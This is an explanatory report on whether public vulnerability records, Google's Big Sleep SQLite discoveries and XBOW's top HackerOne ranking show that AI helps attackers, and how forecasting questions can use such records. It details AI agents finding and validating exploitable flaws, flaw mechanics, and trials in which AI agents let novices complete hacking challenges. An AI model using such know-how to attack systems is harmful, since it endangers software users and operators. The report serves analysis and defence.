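# Public vulnerability discoveries, hacking contests and bug bounty rankings as evidence that AI helps attackers

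## How hacking leaves public records, and what a forecasting question needs from them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them to break in. Some of this ability leaves public traces, which are records of hacking ability that outsiders can inspect. Software makers credit AI tools with finding flaws, AI systems enter hacking contests and appear in the rankings of schemes that pay for flaw reports, and public catalogues list both new flaws and the ones criminals have used. Most traces begin when somebody finds a flaw. Forecasters use public traces to settle questions about whether AI is making attackers more capable, and how well a trace serves that purpose depends on how people produce it.

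### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), the rulebook of the main public catalogue of flaws, also require that use of the weakness harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that an attacker can read data, change data or put a system out of action.

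If a vulnerability makes a photo viewer crash when it opens a damaged image, that image is a proof of concept, a demonstration that the vulnerability is real. An exploit is code or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. To turn the image into an exploit, an attacker would have to shape it so that the viewer runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing, and get past the operating system's defences. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied more than 200 vulnerabilities that their owners had kept secret. The median time from finding a vulnerability to having a working exploit was 22 days, as Federal Times (2017) reported in *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers*.

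Someone who finds a software flaw and wants it fixed tells the software's maker. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that helps finders and makers deal with flaws, describes the next steps in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The maker validates the report and prepares a fix, the public learns of the flaw, and users install the fix. Each step may or may not leave a public record.

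| Step | Record it can leave | Why there may be none |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | An announcement by the finder | The finder keeps or sells it |
| The finder demonstrates it | Published proof of concept | The code stays in a private report |
| The finder reports it | Points in a bug bounty ranking | Most reports are confidential |
| The maker checks it | A payment, or a maker's statistics | Makers seldom publish rejections |
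| An authority numbers it | A CVE record | Nobody plans to disclose the flaw |
| The maker patches it | Release notes, a credit to the finder | The maker fixes it silently |
| An attacker exploits it | An incident report, an entry in a list of exploited flaws | Nobody notices the attack |

The steps can also happen in a different order. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, or one with no fix available when someone finds or uses it, so attacks may come before a fix. An n-day is a public vulnerability that remains unpatched on some machines, and attackers can keep using it until owners install the update. The maker of an online service can repair its own servers without telling anyone. Makers of installed software occasionally do much the same, and CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* allows for these "silent fixes", which reach users before the public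 knows about the vulnerability.

Vulnerabilities are mostly reported in private. Bug bounty schemes pay outsiders to report them, often through a platform such as HackerOne. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), most of these schemes still let the company decide whether to make the flaw public. The main alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder publishes once a patch exists or a deadline passes, commonly 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities, has a page called *Reporting Transparency*, which is a rare public list of reports made before the flaws are fixed. On November 3, 2026, it listed more than 40 unfixed flaws within their deadlines and six past them, giving the product and dates but no technical detail.

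The maker then triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. Participants in a July 2026 forum on AI and vulnerability discovery named triage as the main bottleneck, according to the CVE Program's notes (2026). They described AI-written reports as a mixture of genuine finds, duplicates and false alarms. Makers seldom publish the reports they reject, so outsiders usually see the finds but not the number of failed attempts.

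A flaw that passes triage may receive a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability one identifier. The record comes from a CVE numbering authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to issue these identifiers, which is often the maker of the affected software. The maker's CNA gets the first chance to issue the identifier. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have someone else issue the identifier. If the maker is not a CNA and will not request an identifier, the finder can apply to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that serves as the issuer of last resort.

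If a CNA cannot tell whether two problems need separate fixes, it should give them one identifier. If it is unsure whether something is a vulnerability, it should lean towards assigning an identifier. It is not allowed to number a flaw that nobody intends to disclose, or one that somebody planted for teaching or research, as many hacking contests do. The record must name an affected product and the type of flaw. It does not have to name the finder or their tools, so AI's part in a discovery can go unrecorded even when everyone has followed the rules.

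Many records also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and anything above that is critical. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, plots flaws by when they were published, not when they were discovered. Its monthly total, which roughly quadrupled between October 2025 and October 2026, therefore depends partly on how fast people check and publish flaws.

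At the last step, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security firm VulnCheck keep separate lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), the flaws each has listed as used in real attacks. Somebody has to notice an attack before either can list the flaw. Google gives the same caution about its yearly count of exploited zero-days, which covers only cases that someone detected and disclosed.

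An attacker who finds a flaw and keeps it secret leaves no public record. CERT/CC left private exploits out of its list of observable events because observers nearly always infer them later, from a published exploit or an attack. In RAND's collection, 40 per cent of the flaws were still not publicly known, and the average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and may not be typical. Governments also keep flaws secret. The United States disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. It did not publish the number it still holds. If AI doubled an agency's stock of secret flaws, every public count could stay the same.

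Biological capability leaves fewer public records than hacking does, because tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons are rare, expensive and restricted by law and ethics, and evaluators sometimes withhold the results (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A software flaw is easier to demonstrate safely on one's own computer, and software makers have a reason to publish flaws because they need users to install patches.

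### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question asks people for the probability of an event or an estimate of a number, and someone later settles it against what happened. The headline states the question briefly. The resolution criteria are the written rules that decide the answer, and the resolution source is the publication or body whose data or statement settles it. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, distinguishes the closing date, until which forecasters can change their predictions, from the resolution date, when the platform expects to know the answer. The question also needs to state the period it covers, in absolute dates.

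"Will AI make hackers more dangerous by 2028?" would fail what Metaculus, following the psychologist Philip Tetlock, calls the clairvoyance test, because someone who could see the future perfectly would still not know whether to answer yes. A question writer therefore looks for something countable. Suppose a security firm called Lantern publishes a list of home-router flaws that attackers have used and marks some entries "AI-assisted". A clairvoyant could answer the question "Will the Lantern List contain at least 20 AI-assisted entries dated 2027?", with Lantern's website as the source and December 31, 2027 as the closing date.

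Good criteria also cover awkward cases, such as Lantern withdrawing an entry, and name a source to use if the list disappears. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, and only its staff may settle them. It also asks authors whether they want to forecast a particular source or the truth behind it, and assumes the truth unless they specify otherwise. The choice can reverse an answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the question resolved negatively because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. The wording was clear, but it tied the answer to an announcement rather than to the launch forecasters cared about.

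### Attacker uplift

Attacker uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what the same attackers would achieve without it. We can observe only the first, because there is no version of this year without AI.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the missing quantity with a model. They combine four factors: the number of attackers (*N*), the attempts each makes in a year (*f*), the probability that an attempt succeeds (*p*) and the damage from each success (*D*). In its simplest form, the expected damage in a year is

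*R* = *N* × *f* × *p* × *D*

and uplift is the gap between *R* with AI and *R* without it. AI might raise the success rate, which they call efficacy uplift, or the number of attacks, which is volume uplift. With target uplift, attackers can take on larger and better-defended victims. The no-AI baseline comes from threat reports, past cases and expert review, and the effect of AI from the estimates of human experts and of language models that play experts. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

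A count of recorded attacks is roughly *N* × *f* × *p* × *d*, where *d* is the share of successful attacks that someone detects and records. Suppose a list shows 200 attacks one year and 300 the next. If 1,000 attacks succeeded in both years and detection improved from 20 to 30 per cent, the count grew by half while attackers gained nothing. Or detection may have stayed at 20 per cent while successful attacks rose to 1,500, but only because higher ransoms drew in criminals who would have come without AI. A count can also hold steady at 200 while AI helps attackers a great deal, if defenders have improved so much that the same attackers without AI would have produced a count of only 100. The count doesn't measure damage.

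A controlled trial avoids this problem by creating its own comparison group. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools and set everyone the same hacking challenges. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, and the differences were generally too small to rule out chance.

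That estimate was out of date within months, because the participants had used 2025 chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that can run commands itself. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that needed no real knowledge of hacking. The second study had no new control group, but the people who failed in the first are a fair rough baseline. Neither study included active defenders, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain against a company that is watching its network.

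The word "uplift" also appears in AI developers' safety policies, where a finding of uplift can trigger extra precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without saying how much uplift is material. A forecasting question that used the phrase would have the same problem.

### Five tests for a public trace

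Trials are too expensive to repeat every month, so forecasters use public records instead. The Lantern question is well worded but relies on a poor record.

A forecasting question needs a record that changes when attackers become more capable. Lantern's data come from 300 decoy routers that its engineers have connected to the internet. If attackers start finding router flaws twice as fast and use them widely, some will hit the decoys and the list will grow, but it won't grow if they save the new flaws for banks and ministries. The list would also grow if Lantern installed another 300 decoys. Dividing the entries by the number of decoys would partly correct for that, but no calculation can recover attacks that never reached a decoy.

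A forecasting question also needs records that identify AI's part in attacks. Lantern's analysts mark an entry "AI-assisted" when the attack code contains the tidy explanatory comments typical of a chatbot. This method misses attackers who delete the comments and may wrongly include people who write tidy comments themselves. Real data often lack even this label. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to establish the trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms but abstained because no available source sorted breaches by the degree of AI involvement. The substitute measures moved in opposite directions, with breaches at large organisations falling between the two periods and breaches across the sector rising by about 40 per cent. The researchers also assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve AI in some way. If they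 are right, a yes-or-no label would do little to distinguish these attacks, and a useful record would have to show what the AI contributed.

The people who decide what goes into a record may have an interest in the answer. Lantern sells AI-based protection for routers, so a long list of AI attacks is good advertising. Its analysts could bias the list without lying, simply by counting doubtful cases as AI attacks. A software maker that acts as the CNA for its own products has the opposite interest, since it would rather have fewer flaws on its record. Publishing the evidence for each entry helps, as does giving outsiders a way to dispute it.

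A fourth test is how easily someone could force the result. This is easiest when a question depends on a single count that is close to its threshold. Suppose the list has 19 AI-assisted entries in mid-December 2027, and someone who has bet on "yes" needs one more. They could get it by having a chatbot rewrite an old router attack and aiming it at Lantern's decoys, which would be a crime but would take little effort. *Best practices for question writing* includes "trivial pathways" and badly aligned incentives among the ways a question can fail, and Metaculus discourages wording that would reward anyone for causing harm. Lantern's list would be harder to manipulate if each entry required several unrelated victims.

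Finally, a forecasting question needs a record that its maintainers will keep in the same way until the question closes. Lantern might widen its definition of "AI-assisted", start charging for access or sell the list to a competitor. A fallback source helps if the list disappears, but not if it continues under the same name with a new method. The question's author can guard against a new method by naming the current version and saving a copy of the list when the question opens. Even with a stable record, the question needs a date for reading the total, because CNAs may merge, split or reject CVE records after publication. The total for 2027 could therefore differ between January and June 2028.

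## Google's Big Sleep and the SQLite flaws

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google uses to look for unknown vulnerabilities. It is a language model that works in steps and can run software tools, and Project Zero develops it with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Its two best-known finds are both in SQLite, a free database engine built into many other programs. Google presented each as a first for AI, but the circumstances were very different. In 2024 the agent examined code that SQLite's developers had not yet released. In 2025 it helped analysts who already knew that attackers had found a flaw.

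### A flaw in unreleased code

The 2024 flaw was in generate_series, an optional SQLite feature that produces a table of consecutive numbers. A query can restrict this table by its start, stop or step value. SQLite subtracts 1 from the chosen column's position to get a number from 0 to 2, then records the restriction in that slot of a small array. If the query restricts the row identifier instead, the position is the special value −1, so the subtraction gives −2 and SQLite writes two slots before the array begins. This stack buffer underflow damages whatever sits next to the array on the stack, the memory where a running function keeps its working data. A one-line query triggers it by asking for the numbers 1 to 10 and then for the row whose identifier is 1.

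Big Sleep grew out of an earlier system called Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) built to work the way a human researcher does. The agent can look up any function in the code, run Python scripts and test the program in a debugger, where it can pause the program and inspect its memory. A separate component automatically checks whether the program really crashed. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved every buffer overflow task in a benchmark from Meta when it had Naptime's tools and ten attempts at each task. Without the tools it scored 0.20 out of 1, even with 20 attempts.

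People also chose the starting points for the SQLite experiment. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, then gave the agent the text and description of each remaining change and asked it to look for related problems that the change might have left unfixed (Google Project Zero, 2024). Researchers call this variant analysis, and attackers do it too, because similar flaws often remain after one is fixed.

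The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent's first test failed because it needed a component missing from the team's copy of SQLite. The agent then switched to generate_series and caused a crash, though from a slightly different flaw than the one it had been pursuing. Its explanation, vague until then, became accurate once it had a crash to examine.

The agent demonstrated only a crash. Its copy of SQLite contained a debugging check that stopped the program as soon as the bad number appeared. The researchers worked out that in an ordinary copy without the check, the write would corrupt a pointer, a stored memory address that SQLite uses moments later. They judged this "likely exploitable" but published no exploit. They reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

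Researchers would normally look for such a flaw with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random input until something breaks. Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, OSS-Fuzz, had missed it because it tested SQLite without generate_series. Project Zero then ran a fuzzer on the program the agent had examined, but it did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours. The team gave this result little weight because the fuzzer was poorly suited to SQL, the language of database queries. They thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as Big Sleep.

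### A flaw that attackers already had

The second flaw, CVE-2025-6965, affected SQLite versions before 3.50.2. When a query computes totals or averages, SQLite gives each column involved a number. The flawed versions shortened that number to a signed 16-bit value, which cannot exceed 32,767, so in a query with enough columns 32,768 became −32,768. SQLite then used the negative number as a position in an array, and read and wrote memory outside the array. These details come from a Google advisory that Coopersmith (2025, *SQLite*) posted to a security mailing list.

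Google announced the discovery on July 15, 2025, more than two weeks after the fix. In *A summer of security* (2025), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that Big Sleep had discovered the flaw "based on intel from Google Threat Intelligence", its group that tracks hackers. He described the flaw as "known only to threat actors" and said that Google had stopped them before they could use it.

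A Google spokesperson gave a fuller account in The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. The threat intelligence group had found traces of hackers preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell which flaw it was. It passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google would not describe the indicators or name the hackers. It also refused to give SecurityWeek technical details for *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, and the publication could not establish what information the agent had received.

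How impressive the discovery was depends on that missing information. If the analysts had recovered part of the hackers' query, with its tens of thousands of columns, Big Sleep only had to trace it to the faulty line, but if they knew only that the target contained SQLite, the agent had to search a large body of code. Even then, it had an advantage over someone searching from scratch because its operators knew there was a flaw worth finding.

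Google, which issued the CVE identifier, credited its agent with a smaller role than Walker did. The CVE record, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), lists the finder as "Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The field for how the finder discovered the flaw contains "UNKNOWN".

The case is therefore weak evidence that AI can find such flaws unaided, but a strong example of a useful defence. Analysts had evidence that an attack was being prepared, but they could not stop it without identifying the flaw. They identified it with Big Sleep's help, and SQLite's makers released a fix on June 28. Nobody outside Google can tell how long the analysts would have needed without the agent, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

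The fix also took time to reach the programs that contain SQLite. The CVE record lists Apple's operating systems before version 26 as affected, and Siemens added two of its industrial products in April 2026. After publication, the flaw was an n-day (a publicly known vulnerability) for anyone still running an old version.

Google's statement implies that the hackers had an exploit or were close to one, but no public evidence confirms this. CISA rated exploitation as "none" when the CVE record appeared, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025). By April 2026 it had changed the rating to "poc", for proof of concept. At the time of the announcement, SecurityWeek found no SQLite flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, though it noted that the list is incomplete.

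Sources also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Walker called it critical, but Google's own CVSS score was 7.2, which is rated high, not critical. *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists a score of 9.8 under an older version of the scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database later gave 7.7 under that version. SQLite's developers point out that an attacker must first be able to run SQL commands of their choosing, which few applications allow. They consider very few of the CVEs written about their software to be real vulnerabilities. Whether this flaw counts as a critical one found by AI therefore depends on the source and the date.

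### What "AI-found zero-day" can mean

If a forecasting question had asked whether AI would find a zero-day in widely used software by the end of 2025, each condition below would be a reasonable reading of that wording or something a careful author might add to it.

| Condition | 2024 flaw | CVE-2025-6965 |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite's makers did not know of it | Met | Met |
| Nobody else knew of it | Met, as far as anyone can tell | Not met, according to Google |
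| It was in released software | Not met | Met |
| Attackers used it before the fix | Not met | No known attack |
| The AI had no clue to this particular flaw | Mostly met, though people chose the starting points | Not met |
| SQLite's makers list a CVE for it | Not met | Met |

A question that required both released software and no clue to the flaw would have counted neither find.

AI companies tend to use the loosest meaning of "zero-day". AISLE, a security company whose AI system finds flaws, defines a zero-day as one "unknown to the maintainers at time of disclosure", in a post quoted in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). By that definition, almost any new flaw that an outsider reports is a zero-day. Nobody can verify that a flaw meets the strictest definition, unknown to everyone, because attackers don't disclose the flaws they know about. Without the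 traces that Google's analysts noticed, CVE-2025-6965 would have looked like a flaw nobody else knew about.

Flaws in released and unreleased code should be treated separately because a flaw found before release never endangers users, though finding it may take just as much skill. The press has blurred this difference. The headline of ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* placed the 2024 flaw "in the wild", a phrase that security researchers normally keep for flaws used in real attacks. Requiring a CVE doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of flaw either. SQLite's makers list no CVE for the 2024 flaw, but they do list one from 2019 for a mistake that also never reached an official release.

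The term "AI-found" is equally imprecise. Google DeepMind (2025) named Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz together as AI-based efforts that had found new zero-days. In Big Sleep, a language model reads the code, forms a theory about what is wrong and writes the test that causes the crash. OSS-Fuzz is a fuzzing service. A model can help it by writing the small programs that pass random input to the software under test, but the fuzzer still produces the input that breaks the software. A question author should exclude that kind of help when measuring how well models understand code, but include it when counting all the flaws AI helps find.

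### The claims to be first

In 2024 Project Zero wrote that it believed Big Sleep's find was the first public example of an AI agent discovering a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety issue in widely used real-world software. Memory-safety issues are mistakes that let a program read or write the wrong part of its memory.

Google's claim covers only exploitable memory-safety flaws found by an AI agent, and each of these limits excludes an earlier discovery. Team Atlanta had already found a flaw in SQLite in 2024, during a US government contest for AI systems, and Project Zero credited that find with inspiring its choice of target. But the flaw made SQLite follow a null pointer, which usually causes only a crash. In October 2024 the security firm Protect AI announced that its tool Vulnhuntr, which uses a language model to read Python code, had found more than a dozen zero-days. Those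 were mostly mistakes in how web applications handle input, not memory-safety flaws. Google's Chrome team had used language models to improve fuzzing since 2023, but those models assisted a fuzzer and were not agents. With these limits Google's claim is plausible, but it would be wrong to call its discovery the first zero-day found by AI.

In 2025, Google claimed that Big Sleep was the first AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the evidence of an attempt is private. Other companies or governments may also have done the same earlier without announcing it.

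### Big Sleep since the SQLite finds

In July 2025, Willis (2025) wrote that Big Sleep would try Project Zero's new practice of listing reports before the flaws are fixed. The first batch followed in August. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* listed flaws in a multimedia framework, printer software and the database Redis, among other programs, with impact ratings from low to high. According to Çelebi's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025), Big Sleep found and reproduced the flaws, and people checked them before Google sent the reports. That autumn, Chrome's release notes (copy kept by FreeBSD) credited "Google Big Sleep" for flaws in V8, the browser's JavaScript engine.

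Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Big Sleep and CodeMender, an agent that also repairs flaws, check every change to Chrome's code once a day. In May 2026, these checks kept more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users, but Google does not say how many each tool found. Much larger numbers come from a newer system, which the Chrome team built around Gemini in early 2026 and later opened to other models. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, and SecurityWeek put the year's total at over 1,800 by late July. The new system also found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years.

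These finds do poorly on the first of the five tests for a public trace, which is how well it measures what attackers can do. The number of finds rises when Google runs its agents more often or on more code, and flaws blocked before release are never available to attackers. The finds do suggest a minimum for what attackers can do, since an attacker with a comparable model and similar tools could probably find some of the same flaws in released software.

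It has also become harder to tell from the record which flaws AI found. Chrome release notes from August (Google, 2026) and September (Google, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, 2026) credit the company's internal finds only to "Google", so a reader cannot tell whether Big Sleep, the newer system or an employee found a given flaw.

Google has an interest in the answer and a role at nearly every stage. It builds the models, makes some of the software they examine, issues many of the CVE identifiers and writes the announcements. In 2024 it volunteered details that weakened its case, such as how well a better fuzzer would probably have done, but in 2025 it withheld the details that mattered most. Outside developers can confirm that a flaw in their software is real, as SQLite's did, but not how Google found it.

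An outsider would struggle to control the answer to a question about how many flaws Big Sleep has reported, but Google could do so by choosing when to publish. In August 2025, it announced 20 flaws at once.

This evidence is weakest on stability. Within a year, Google changed how it credits its finds in Chrome and moved much of the work to a system with no public name. A question based on the number of Chrome flaws credited to "Google Big Sleep" could have shown a collapse in 2026, even though AI was finding more flaws in Chrome than ever.

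## XBOW at the top of the HackerOne ranking

In June 2025 XBOW, an AI system built by a start-up of the same name, took first place in a ranking of people who report security flaws on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Big Sleep could read SQLite's source code, but XBOW tested live websites from the outside, as most attackers would have to. The websites' owners judged its reports, so its record depends partly on people with no stake in XBOW's success.

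### Points and rankings

A new HackerOne account starts with 100 reputation points, and each report can raise or lower the total. HackerOne's *Reputation* explains the scale.

| What happens to the report | Points |
|---|---|
| The owner accepts it as valid or fixes the flaw | +7 |
| It duplicates someone else's valid report | Usually +2 |
| The owner closes it as "informative", with no action needed | 0 |
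| The owner closes it as not applicable | −5 |
| The owner closes it as spam | −10 |
| The owner pays a bounty | A further +10 to +50 |

The bounty bonus depends on how the payment compares with the average for the same programme. A payment at least one standard deviation above that average earns 50 points. A small bounty from a programme that usually pays little can therefore earn as much reputation as a large one from a programme that usually pays a lot. Many organisations also run vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but pay nothing, and most of these still award points.

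HackerOne turns the points into many rankings. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, visitors can rank hackers by total reputation, by reputation from high and critical flaws only, by country, by type of flaw or by type of target. They can also choose paid programmes, unpaid ones or both, and see the rankings for a quarter, a year or all time.

XBOW led HackerOne's US reputation ranking in the second quarter of 2025, as HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*. Readers see this ranking only after they select the quarter and then the country. In the Hacker News discussion of *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, one reader saw "a different picture" on XBOW's profile until another explained this. The country rankings include only hackers who have chosen to list a country, so XBOW had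 not necessarily beaten every American on the platform. Help Net Security's *XBOW's AI reached the top ranks on HackerOne*, about the start-up's $75 million funding round, nevertheless put XBOW first on the global ranking, a claim the company's own June announcement had not made.

### What XBOW submitted

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives an unusually full account of the company's results. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the outcomes it listed add up to 1,044.

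| Outcome by late June 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| New or awaiting the owner's review | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Owners had ruled on 886 of these and accepted 433, or 49 per cent. Most of the 303 accepted but unfixed reports had gone to unpaid programmes, which only acknowledged the flaw. Some of the "informative" reports described real flaws of a kind the programme had excluded, such as flaws in another company's software. XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of the 36 "not applicable" reports themselves. These results are respectable, but they contradict the same announcement's claim that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real problem.

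XBOW reported that owners had rated its submissions over the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That makes 885 rated reports, but only 591 reports in XBOW's whole record were accepted or still undecided. Close to 300 of the rated reports must therefore have been duplicates or ended without credit. Some of these may have been rated critical, so owners confirmed at most 54 new critical flaws in that period.

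Other published totals measure different things. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits XBOW with 285 reported vulnerabilities but doesn't date or define the figure. It could be an earlier count of accepted reports, or a count for part of the period. HackerOne later counted more than 560 valid reports from all autonomous agents in 2025, which is compatible with 433 from XBOW if XBOW was by far the most active agent.

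The largest figure, more than 1,000, counts XBOW's submissions. *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* (Abdullahi, 2025) correctly calls them "vulnerability reports". It would be wrong to call them all zero-days, because owners had not accepted most of them and already had another report of the flaw in 208 cases. Many of the rest were mistakes in a single organisation's website, which its owner can fix for everyone at once. The usual meaning of "zero-day" fits much better with a previously unknown flaw that XBOW found on more than 2,000 machines running GlobalProtect, a remote-access product from Palo Alto Networks.

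### From target to report

HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of targets, so XBOW's engineers built software to choose among them. Language models, with some help from people, read each programme's rules to work out which web addresses the system was allowed to test. They made mistakes, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. The software then searched for more addresses belonging to the same organisations and scored each site on signals such as login forms, the number of reachable pages and whether it had a firewall. Large organisations often keep several copies of a website for testing, so XBOW compared the text and screenshots of sites and grouped near-identical ones to avoid attacking the same flaw repeatedly.

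An AI agent then received a web address and sometimes login details. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, says the agent worked alone from that point until it reported its exploits. Each task had a time limit, and if one took more than 100 attempts, engineers saw this as a sign that the system needed adjusting.

Language models often describe convincing flaws that do not exist. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), a New York University professor who works at XBOW, writes in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that letting a model run commands to check its own finding does not solve this. XBOW instead passes each finding to a separate checker, called a validator. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in the browsers of a website's visitors, the validator opens the page in an automated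 browser and checks whether the script runs. A persuasive but false explanation therefore does not affect the result. NYU Tandon presents such fixed tests as XBOW's alternative to language models, but XBOW acknowledges that some of its validators use one. De Moor put the rate of false findings at zero to 10 per cent, depending on the type of flaw.

XBOW's security staff then read every report before sending it, as HackerOne required. Prins had announced HackerOne's rules for AI agents in *Welcome, Hackbots* in early 2025, when XBOW ranked 11th in the United States. Under those rules, human experts had to investigate and confirm each possible flaw before submission. XBOW describes its system as "fully autonomous", which is accurate only for the search. The published figures count only submitted reports, so they omit any false findings that the staff caught.

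### What the points reward

If the current scale applied in June 2025, XBOW's 433 accepted reports were worth about 3,000 points before counting any bounties. A hacker who earned the top bounty bonus every time would have needed about 53 reports to match that. Either approach can take a hacker to the top, and Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW got there with many reports of low to medium severity. He put XBOW's score at around 17, apparently on HackerOne's impact scale, which runs to 50.

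XBOW's history fits his description. By early 2025 it had sent 65 reports, 20 of which it counted as critical. In the 90 days before it took first place, 54 of its 885 rated reports were critical, so the share had fallen from 31 to 6 per cent. XBOW climbed from 11th to first by sending far more reports, although they were not more serious on average. It might have done less well on HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard*, which multiplies a hacker's reputation by percentiles for the accuracy and impact of their reports.

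Choosing the right programmes also helps. A commenter on Hacker News compared XBOW's record at two companies. At Walt Disney, which pays no bounties, 22 of XBOW's 24 closed reports were valid, compared with three of 43 at AT&T, which pays up to $5,000. Paid programmes may attract better hackers, who leave fewer easy flaws to find. But other commenters pointed out that Disney's programme covers many more websites and AT&T's excludes many more types of flaw, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from harder targets and how much from the rules.

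XBOW did best at finding flaws that a machine can confirm for itself. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such systems find differ widely in impact but are relatively easy to test for and confirm. Prins contrasted them with business-process flaws, such as a loophole in a workflow, which a hacker can recognise only by understanding what the application is supposed to do.

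De Moor said that XBOW's bounties had so far brought in less than the system cost to run. An individual who lives on bounties would have to stop, but XBOW, a start-up with $117 million in total funding, could carry on because it was also gaining training data and publicity. Several people told CyberScoop that comparing a company's system with individual hackers was unfair.

XBOW has a good answer to much of this criticism. Its targets were live systems, some belonging to well-known companies, and their owners accepted hundreds of its reports. Dolan-Gavitt replied on Hacker News that every report came with executable proof. De Moor rejected the description of XBOW's finds as superficial and promised to publish harder examples. The critics have shown that first place did not make XBOW the best hacker in America, but their argument is much weaker as evidence that AI cannot help attackers. Criminals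 can profit from easy flaws, so a machine that finds such flaws on thousands of websites would be useful to them.

### Changes to the ranking

HackerOne began separating individuals from "AI-powered collectives" in August 2025, and dates the announcement to August 5. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins said the change was meant to show how hackers achieved their results. He told CyberScoop that many hackers use AI, but that XBOW was a company with several employees and venture funding.

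On August 18, XBOW announced that it had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and was no longer focused on climbing the ranking. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) wrote that the company had answered its question of whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one. It would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release, and use HackerOne to try out experimental features. XBOW cited its ranking again when it announced new funding in March 2026.

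In 2026, HackerOne replaced its earlier distinction with a more formal one between individuals and businesses. Under HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since May 11, anyone who hacks for a company must say so. The people behind a company account may not send duplicate reports to the same programme through other accounts. HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts* explains that the ranking now shows individuals by default and that visitors must use a filter to see businesses. The business label does not mean that an account uses AI, and there is no separate way to register an AI agent. Someone who runs an AI agent alone, for their own benefit, still appears as an individual.

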